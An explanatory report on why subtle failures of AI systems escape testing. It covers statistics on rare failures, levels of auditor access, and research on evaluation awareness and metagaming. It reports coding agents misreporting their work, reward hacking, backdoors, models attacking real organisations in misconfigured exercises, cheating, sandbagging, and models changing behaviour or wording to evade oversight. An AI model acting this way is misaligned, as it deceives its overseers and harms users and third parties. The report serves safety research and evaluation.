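# Detecting subtle failures in advanced AI systems, and what open scrutiny can and cannot catch

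## What makes a failure subtle, and the steps from failure to repair

An AI system fails when it does something its developers or users did not want. Many failures are obvious, such as when a chatbot returns an error message or a model writes code that does not run. Others get through testing, expert review and months of ordinary use without anyone noticing. Research on how people find and repair such failures draws on software engineering, computer security and machine learning. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out many steps on a computer, such as editing files and running commands, and then report what they did.

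In an invented example, a software company uses a coding agent to fix bugs. After each fix, the agent runs automated tests and reports the results. About once in 20,000 tasks, the testing software skips a test because a component the test needs is missing, and the agent reports that the test passed. The fix usually works anyway, but occasionally it doesn't, and the company ships a faulty program to customers. Nobody at the company opens the log, because the report looks the same as all the others.

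Real reports contain similar errors, and far more often than once in 20,000. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked each report against the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. In one case from the same collection, similar to the invented example, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, kept only the summary line of its output and announced "All clean." That line can appear even when Biome has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. The 37% figure includes claims that merely went further than the evidence, and it may not hold for other developers, since those in the collection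 chose to make their logs public.

A wrong report matters more when the work behind it is also flawed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. The unread files probably explain most of that difference. The false claim matters because it removes the user's reason to read those files.

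A subtle failure, then, is unwanted behaviour that ordinary testing or use is likely to miss. It can escape notice for five reasons:

- It is rare. A trial of a few hundred tasks will probably contain no example of the coding agent's false report.
- It depends on context. A medical assistant gives the right dose when the question is in English and the wrong dose when the same question is in Portuguese.
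- It looks plausible. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong repository.
- It is thin on the ground in any single case. A hiring tool scores applicants from one district slightly too low, and only an average over thousands of scores would show it.
- It lies hidden inside the model. Someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a particular string appears in the request (a backdoor), and no tester has any reason to type that string.

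These reasons often combine. The false test report, for example, is both rare and plausible. A backdoor is an extreme case of dependence on context. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece with no new data, argues that some failures also weaken the habits that would have caught them. In the invented case, thousands of accurate reports give the company's staff good reason to stop opening logs, so they are less likely to catch the false one.

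Some subtle failures come from training. Developers train many models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and it always measures what the developer wants imperfectly. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. If a grader reads the agent's report but not the log, "all tests passed" earns the same reward whether or not the tests ran. Yang and colleagues cite a documented example, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model had to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and its scores from the judging model rose while its accuracy did not.

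A false report is not proof of reward hacking, however. The agent may simply have misread a log.

### From failure to repair

Six things have to happen, in order, before a developer has dealt with a failure:

1. Exercise: the failure occurs in a run that someone is able to observe.
2. Recognition: a person or a monitoring program identifies it as a failure.
3. Report: the news reaches someone who can act on it.
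4. Diagnosis: the developer finds the cause.
5. Repair: the developer removes or contains the cause, and shows that the change works outside the test that exposed the problem.
6. Adoption: the repair reaches the systems that people are using.

Detection consists of the first two steps and ends when someone recognises the failure. Resolution starts with the report, and a failure counts as resolved only after step six.

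The chance that a failure gets all the way through is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

P(resolution) = P(exercise) × P(recognition | exercise) × P(report | recognition) × P(diagnosis | report) × P(repair | diagnosis) × P(adoption | repair)

Each term in the formula is conditional on the earlier steps, so the steps need not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of resolution is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Detection, which covers two of the steps, succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Perfect detection would raise the chance of resolution only to 41%, because the other four steps would still have to succeed. The chance of resolution also cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If only 10% of repairs reach the systems in use, no improvement elsewhere can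 raise it above 10%.

The formula covers only failures that people resolve on purpose. It leaves out cases where a developer retrains a model for unrelated reasons and removes a failure that nobody had noticed.

Conversation logs show some of the steps between failure and repair. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The method misses failures that developers did not notice or fixed without comment. The logs show a resolution in 9.33% of episodes, but this is not the resolution rate, because the outcome of the rest is unknown. Where the logs do show a resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% of cases and only after the developer pushed back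 in 91.49%.

Even these resolutions mostly fix only the case at hand. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after the user objected that its code discarded every database instruction, because each one began with a comment. Fixing that code helps one user with one database, but the model still tends to announce fixes it has not checked. Tang and colleagues found that a session was more likely to contain a failure that a developer objected to if the previous session in the same repository had contained one (probability 0.519, against 0.336 otherwise). Differences in how hard repositories are to work in may account for part of the gap, but the figures provide no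 evidence that corrections carry over to later sessions.

### Discrete bugs and complex safety challenges

A single figure of 80% also hides large differences between failures. If half of all failures have a 95% chance of passing each step and the other half have a 65% chance, the average per step is still 80%. But about 74% of the first group reach resolution, compared with only 8% of the second.

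*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes discrete bugs from complex safety challenges. Discrete bugs are self-contained flaws, such as interface glitches, data exposures and authentication faults, and are relatively simple to fix once someone has found them. Complex safety challenges arise unpredictably as models become more capable, and even the developers understand them poorly. For example, a large model may have an ability that its smaller predecessors lacked and that nobody programmed. An ability may also go unnoticed until a new way of prompting, or a connection to other software, brings it out, sometimes many months after release. Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or ability it has.

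Most of the difficulty with a discrete bug is in the early steps, when someone has to run into it, recognise it and report it. More observers help, which is one argument for publishing models openly. A complex challenge is also hard to diagnose and repair, because a developer who cannot explain a behaviour may suppress the known examples without removing the cause.

The company cannot tell the two apart from the symptom alone. In the example of the agent and its skipped test, the same false report could have either cause. The software around the model may count skipped tests as passes before the model sees the results. That is a discrete bug, and an engineer can correct it in a line or two. Or the model may see the word "skipped" and write "passed" because training rewarded reports of success. In that case the cause lies somewhere in the model's trained parameters, and there is no faulty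 line to correct.

Engineers could contain the failure without understanding why the model produces it by adding a program that compares every report with its log and blocks any that don't match. The program would not catch false claims that can't be checked against a log.

### Levels of access

How far an investigator can trace a failure depends partly on how much of the system they are allowed to examine. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the trained parameters) and activations (the values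 it computes while processing an input), and lets them fine-tune it (train it further). The paper uses a separate term, "outside-the-box access", for access to training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

The table sets out four practical levels, with the coding agent as the example.

| Access | What it would allow in the case of the coding agent | Who usually has it |
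|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run many tasks and compare the reports with the logs | Users, academics, third-party evaluators, the developer |
| Fine-tuning | See whether further training brings out the false reports or suppresses them | The developer, some evaluators, customers where the developer offers it |
| Weights and activations | Look for internal differences between true and false reports | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone |
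| Training data and internal documents | Check whether training rewarded claims of success that no log supported | The developer, a few evaluators under agreement |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, with or without the training data and code. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a system using access the developer grants.

Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for access that also lets evaluators change the mathematical objective of the training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that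 white-box access typically excludes the training data. To avoid this confusion, Charnock and colleagues rate information separately from access to the model, then combine the two into three levels, from AL1 (queries and minimal information) to AL3 (full model access and comprehensive information). Readers of an evaluation report learn more from a list of what the evaluators could do than from a label such as "white-box".

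Researchers disagree about how much queries alone can establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, partly because the answers are direct evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice. That argument is weaker if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it. Casper and colleagues object that no set of queries can cover the vast number of possible inputs, and that such methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. They also note that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's components separately. So even when queries are enough to detect a failure, diagnosing it will often take more. In the case of the coding agent, queries might reveal the false report, but they would hardly show whether the fault lay in the surrounding software or in the model.

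Developers have all four levels of access. Charnock and colleagues describe how third-party evaluators can often only query the model, sometimes with access to its written reasoning. In a recent exception, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give much broader, "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. This access still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

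How much access academics need to a model depends on what they study. Seger and colleagues observe that queries are often enough to measure a model's abilities, but research on aligning models with human values typically requires fine-tuning, and research on a model's internal workings needs nearly full access. Open-weight models provide that access, although some academic groups lack the computing power to run the largest ones.

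Users can mostly only query the AI system, but they also have the real task, with its files and servers, and that can be enough to detect a failure. For example, the user with the missing database tables found the failure by restarting the server.

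## Failures too rare for testing to sample

The coding agent in the invented example gives a false report about once in 20,000 tasks. If the company tries it on 300 tasks before adopting it, the company has about a 1.5% chance of seeing even one false report.

That figure comes from a short formula. Let p be the chance that a single trial fails, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

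P(at least one failure in n trials) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5% | 39% | about 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.1% | about 30 million |

The numbers in the last column are all about three divided by the failure rate. Statisticians use the same relation in reverse, as the "rule of three", to interpret a test with no failures. If n trials have all passed, the highest failure rate p that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

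After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The coding agent's actual rate is 200 times lower than this bound, but the company could not have learned this from the trial.

A rare failure matters more to a developer with many users than to any one user. A failure that happens once in ten million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts, but at 100 million queries a day it happens about ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. To show with 95% confidence that it should expect less than one such failure a year, a developer with 100 million daily queries would need about 110 billion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. That is three years of its traffic.

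### Test runs that share a fault

All of this assumes that runs are independent, and real test runs often aren't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. If such incidents were scattered at random, a sample of 10,000 runs would contain none about 81% of the time, since (1 − 1/47,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.81.

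But the failures were clustered. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents gives a rate of one in 23,500 and lowers the chance of missing them all to about 65%. More importantly, all six runs were in environments from one outside partner, where a misunderstanding had left internet access open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem with the evaluation supply chain rather than a set of independent model failures.

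The cases do cluster around misconfigured exercises, but the models contributed too. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A failure that is very rare across all runs can still be common when the set-up is faulty.

When failures cluster in particular test set-ups, the chance of seeing them depends mainly on how many different set-ups are tested, and repeating runs within one adds very little. Suppose that one set-up in 1,000 is faulty, and that a model misbehaves in 80% of runs there and never anywhere else. A tester who does 10,000 runs, each in a different set-up, has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing the failure, but the chance falls to about 1% if those runs are done in only ten set-ups.

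Anthropic's count was also incomplete. The first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident and a seventh run. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, compared with one in 47,000 from the first search. Failure rates are hard to interpret without a description of the tasks they cover. These two differ so much mainly because the first search covered only cybersecurity runs in which a model might have reached the internet, while the second included training runs and many tests unrelated to security.

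### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same statistical problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over its 30-year life.

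*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

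Developers usually fix bugs as they find them during testing, so the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli asked whether one could extrapolate this improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

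Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked how confident an observer should be after watching a program run without failure for t₀ hours. If the failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no opinion about it, the chance that the program survives another t hours is:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can justifiably give it even odds of running without failure for the next 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of doing so for the next 9,000. To justify even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the program run without failure for a billion hours. The alternative is to have good reasons, before testing, to believe that the program is reliable.

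A development method's good track record could be one reason to trust a new system. If the method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance. Measuring it seems at least as hard for a newly trained AI model with abilities that its predecessors lacked.

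Mathematical proof can rule out some faults. But a proof may contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but answering whatever a member of the public types is neither a small problem nor a well-understood one.

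Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would together form a highly reliable system. In experiments, this approach improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it still fell well short of the most demanding requirements.

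Some readers took the argument further than Littlewood and Strigini intended. Their 2011 paper, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, denies that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. The paper also objects to people using the argument to claim that, because nobody could demonstrate the required reliability, regulators were right to certify systems without a demonstration.

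The amount of testing that is practical has since grown. Butler and Finelli had noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A language model fits part of that description, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when fast computers make very long tests possible, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the means of judging the results can be trusted. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments are an example of this problem.

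### Forecasting from the worst queries

Testers can learn more from each query than whether it passed or failed. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same query can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Two queries may both produce harmless answers when testers try each one once, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. The first query is a near miss, and testers can use near misses to learn about failures that have not happened yet.

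The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000. This can come from the model's own word probabilities or from asking the same query many times.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let S be the fraction of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line through the ten points: log S = aψ + b.
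4. To forecast the worst query among n, set S to 1/n, solve the line for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

As an invented example of how the line extrapolates, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

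The straight line is an assumption that draws on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics in which the largest values from many different distributions tend toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape is the Gumbel distribution.

The individual probabilities also give the chance that at least one of n queries goes wrong when each gets a single answer:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

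This is the earlier detection formula with a separate p for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this total could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

Their main experiments used queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so some errors must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

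These figures mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A model can phrase the same instructions in many ways, and a smaller experiment accounted for this by sampling repeatedly. Its forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of the model's answers.

The method improves on counting failures, but its range is limited. A line fitted to ten data points is unstable. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from a test of 10,000 prompts to one day at 100 million queries requires four. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

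Repeated sampling is expensive when the elicitation probability is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a technique that Jones and colleagues had suggested. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers far more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

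weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in ten tries and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. Averaging these values over all tries, counting harmless answers as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. The estimate becomes erratic if the two versions differ too much, so the researchers can let the unsafe version write only the opening words and have the original model finish the answer. The estimate will be too low if the original model has ways of failing that the unsafe version rarely produces.

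### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Another line of research looks for the rare inputs themselves. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a deliberately simple version of the problem. Inputs come from a known distribution, the model always outputs its top-scoring token (a word or piece of a word), and the task is to estimate how often that token will be a particular target. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for a very rare target, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

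Wu and Hilton tried two methods. One searches for inputs that produce the target output, then adjusts for how unlikely those inputs are. The other runs n ordinary inputs and records the model's final activations. It splits each activation into the part that favours the target and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations. Some of these may produce the target even though no real input did. This method works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently.

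*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared both approaches with a new one. The input search often found nothing for the rarest targets and returned zero. The recombination method's estimates tended to be too high, especially for those targets.

Their own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, and randomly alters the copies while keeping them plausible and above the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats until the target token ranks first. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. If one activation in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one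 in a billion, even though no stage required sampling anything rarer than one in ten.

Parulekar and Liu checked the estimates against probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton had obtained by brute force from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Even that many inputs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates roughly alike, the new method beat the recombination method in models with one and four layers and about tied with it in a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it mostly overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

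None of this is close to an audit of a commercial model. The test models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. The sampler may also find activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. They also discuss a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues, whose method calculates a network's behaviour from its structure without sampling. It can beat sampling on some rare events, but so far only in untrained networks with random weights.

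### When the trigger is missing from the test

Every method so far needs someone to specify the unwanted behaviour and a source of inputs that can lead to it. If the inputs that cause a failure never appear in the test, p in the detection formula is zero for that test, and the probability of detection, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero however large n is.

Suppose a medical assistant gives the right dose in English but sometimes gives the wrong one in Portuguese. Its developer runs a million tests in English without an error, so the rule of three puts the failure rate below three in a million. If 2% of real questions are in Portuguese and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong, the failure rate in use is one in 1,000, more than 300 times that bound. The bound is correct only for questions in English. Another hundred million error-free tests in English would lower it further without revealing the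 errors in Portuguese.

Gaps in testing can involve ordinary situations as well as extreme cases, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret string. Before the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

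## Models that recognise a test

A developer can close gaps like these by adding the missing situations to its tests. The results will still mislead if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the test. Evaluation awareness means a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the case of the coding agent, it might change a result like this:

1. Cues: the company tries out the agent on a made-up repository, in which every file has the same creation date and the customers are called "Customer A" and "Customer B".
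2. Inference: the agent concludes that this is probably a test.
3. Guess at the objective: it guesses that the company wants to know whether its reports are honest.
4. Change in behaviour: it reports the skipped test as skipped. In a real customer's repository, it would have reported a pass.

A different guess could instead make the agent look worse in the trial than it is. If it guesses that the company is counting repaired bugs, it may claim a pass more readily than it would in real use.

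A model can also notice a test and carry on as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test in its written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. Researchers who search that text for signs of awareness miss any awareness the model doesn't write down.

A short formula shows how noticing and acting combine. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and g the chance that it behaves well. If suspicion is the only difference between the two settings, the evaluation-production gap is:

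success in tests − success in real use = (a in tests − a in real use) × (g when suspicious − g when not)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of test runs and 10% of real runs, and behaves well 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The test then overstates good behaviour by 9 percentage points (0.6 × 0.15). This gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects one.

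### How well models can tell

Models were already good at spotting tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. Some models noticed formatting and synthetic web pages, and the strongest could name a task's benchmark.

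The models could also often tell what a test was for. When the question made clear that the transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the test's purpose 93% of the time. With open-ended questions and no such hint, it did so nearly half the time.

These results show how well models can recognise a test when asked, and the question itself sometimes gave them a hint. They don't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted. The models also guessed "test" too often, which matters outside testing because a model that mistakes a real server for a practice target may do things to it that it would otherwise refuse to do. In Anthropic's misconfigured security exercises, for example, the models attacked real organisations.

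### A test in which models behaved worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. They studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For six models, they compared success on a test called "respecting warnings" with decisions in similar real situations.

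Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning included statements that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

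The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they noticed the test. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%. It was 61.3% when the model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed the opposite objective, resisting prompt injection.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a file. A well-behaved model ignores such instructions and continues with the user's task. Suppose that, in a test, an agent is clearing out old files and finds a note in one folder that forbids deleting anything there. The agent stops if it takes the note for a genuine warning, but if it takes the note for a planted instruction, it deletes the files and fails the test, even though it was trying to pass.

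The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% doesn't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. A model that was going to ignore the warning anyway might have come up with prompt injection as its justification. So Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment, varying what they told the agent. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it an incorrect one.

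The result of telling models the objective is stronger evidence than the result of telling them only that they are being tested. The models already suspected a test in most cases, so an announcement could add only a little. By the formula above, if a model suspects a test in 70% of runs and an announcement raises that to 100%, success changes by only 30% of the full effect of suspicion, which an experiment could easily miss. Telling a model the objective, however, can correct a wrong guess about it.

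According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen warn that their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The matching matters because the gap is the difference between success rates in the test and in the real cases. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in the Codex logs, even a model that never suspected it was being tested would succeed less often in the test.

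### Why another model behaved better

A tentative result from November 2026 seems to point the other way. The rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on tasks fell from 34% to 7% when one line was added saying that its behaviour was being measured. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

The two findings are compatible if a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever it infers the test rewards. A line about measuring behaviour suggests that conduct counts as well as the task score, and most models can infer that good conduct rules out cheating. The line is therefore closer to Hsu and Arnesen's correct objective than to their bare announcement of a test. In their warnings test, by contrast, good conduct had two plausible interpretations, and the wrong one led the models to ignore the warning.

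The line may also have worked simply as a reminder. A model that follows instructions closely might cheat less after any sentence about its conduct, even one that doesn't mention measurement. Testing a reminder without any reference to measurement would help separate the two explanations.

Either way, the result makes it hard to measure how much one version improves on the last. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line, and 46 points less often with it. A developer whose test obviously measured conduct could therefore report twice the improvement of one whose test looked like ordinary work.

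Training can also teach a model that graders reward bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of the tasks were faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. These signs of a test probably had this effect because the model's training had rewarded cheating on graded tasks.

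### Reasoning about the grader

Evaluation awareness is one form of "metagaming", the term Schoen and Nitishinskaya use in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In one of their examples, a model told not to use code for its calculations considers using it anyway, but decides to obey after reasoning that someone might see this in the record. This is metagaming even if the model has no view about whether it is being tested.

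Researchers traced the habit through part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This stage came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve the model's abilities. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), the share of answers in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of those tests were part of the training. On tests of ability that share stayed at zero, but the broader habit of metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

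Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives had a clearer effect. In one test, researchers warned the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Awareness of the test increased significantly during training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block release, the increase disappeared. The rate of awareness in one test may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

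In many of the alignment tests, misbehaviour stayed similarly high or rose as metagaming increased. Models also misjudged what the test rewarded, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

Safety training did not remove the behaviour either. The table compares the model near the end of ability training with the version OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misbehaviour before and after |
|---|---|---|
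| A high score blocks release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Incentive to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In a third test, which asks for an impossible piece of programming, metagaming only fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The log test looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly acknowledges that models getting better at recognising tests may distort the results of anti-scheming training.

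Even when a model writes such thoughts down, a monitor may miss them. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything to do with safety or testing.

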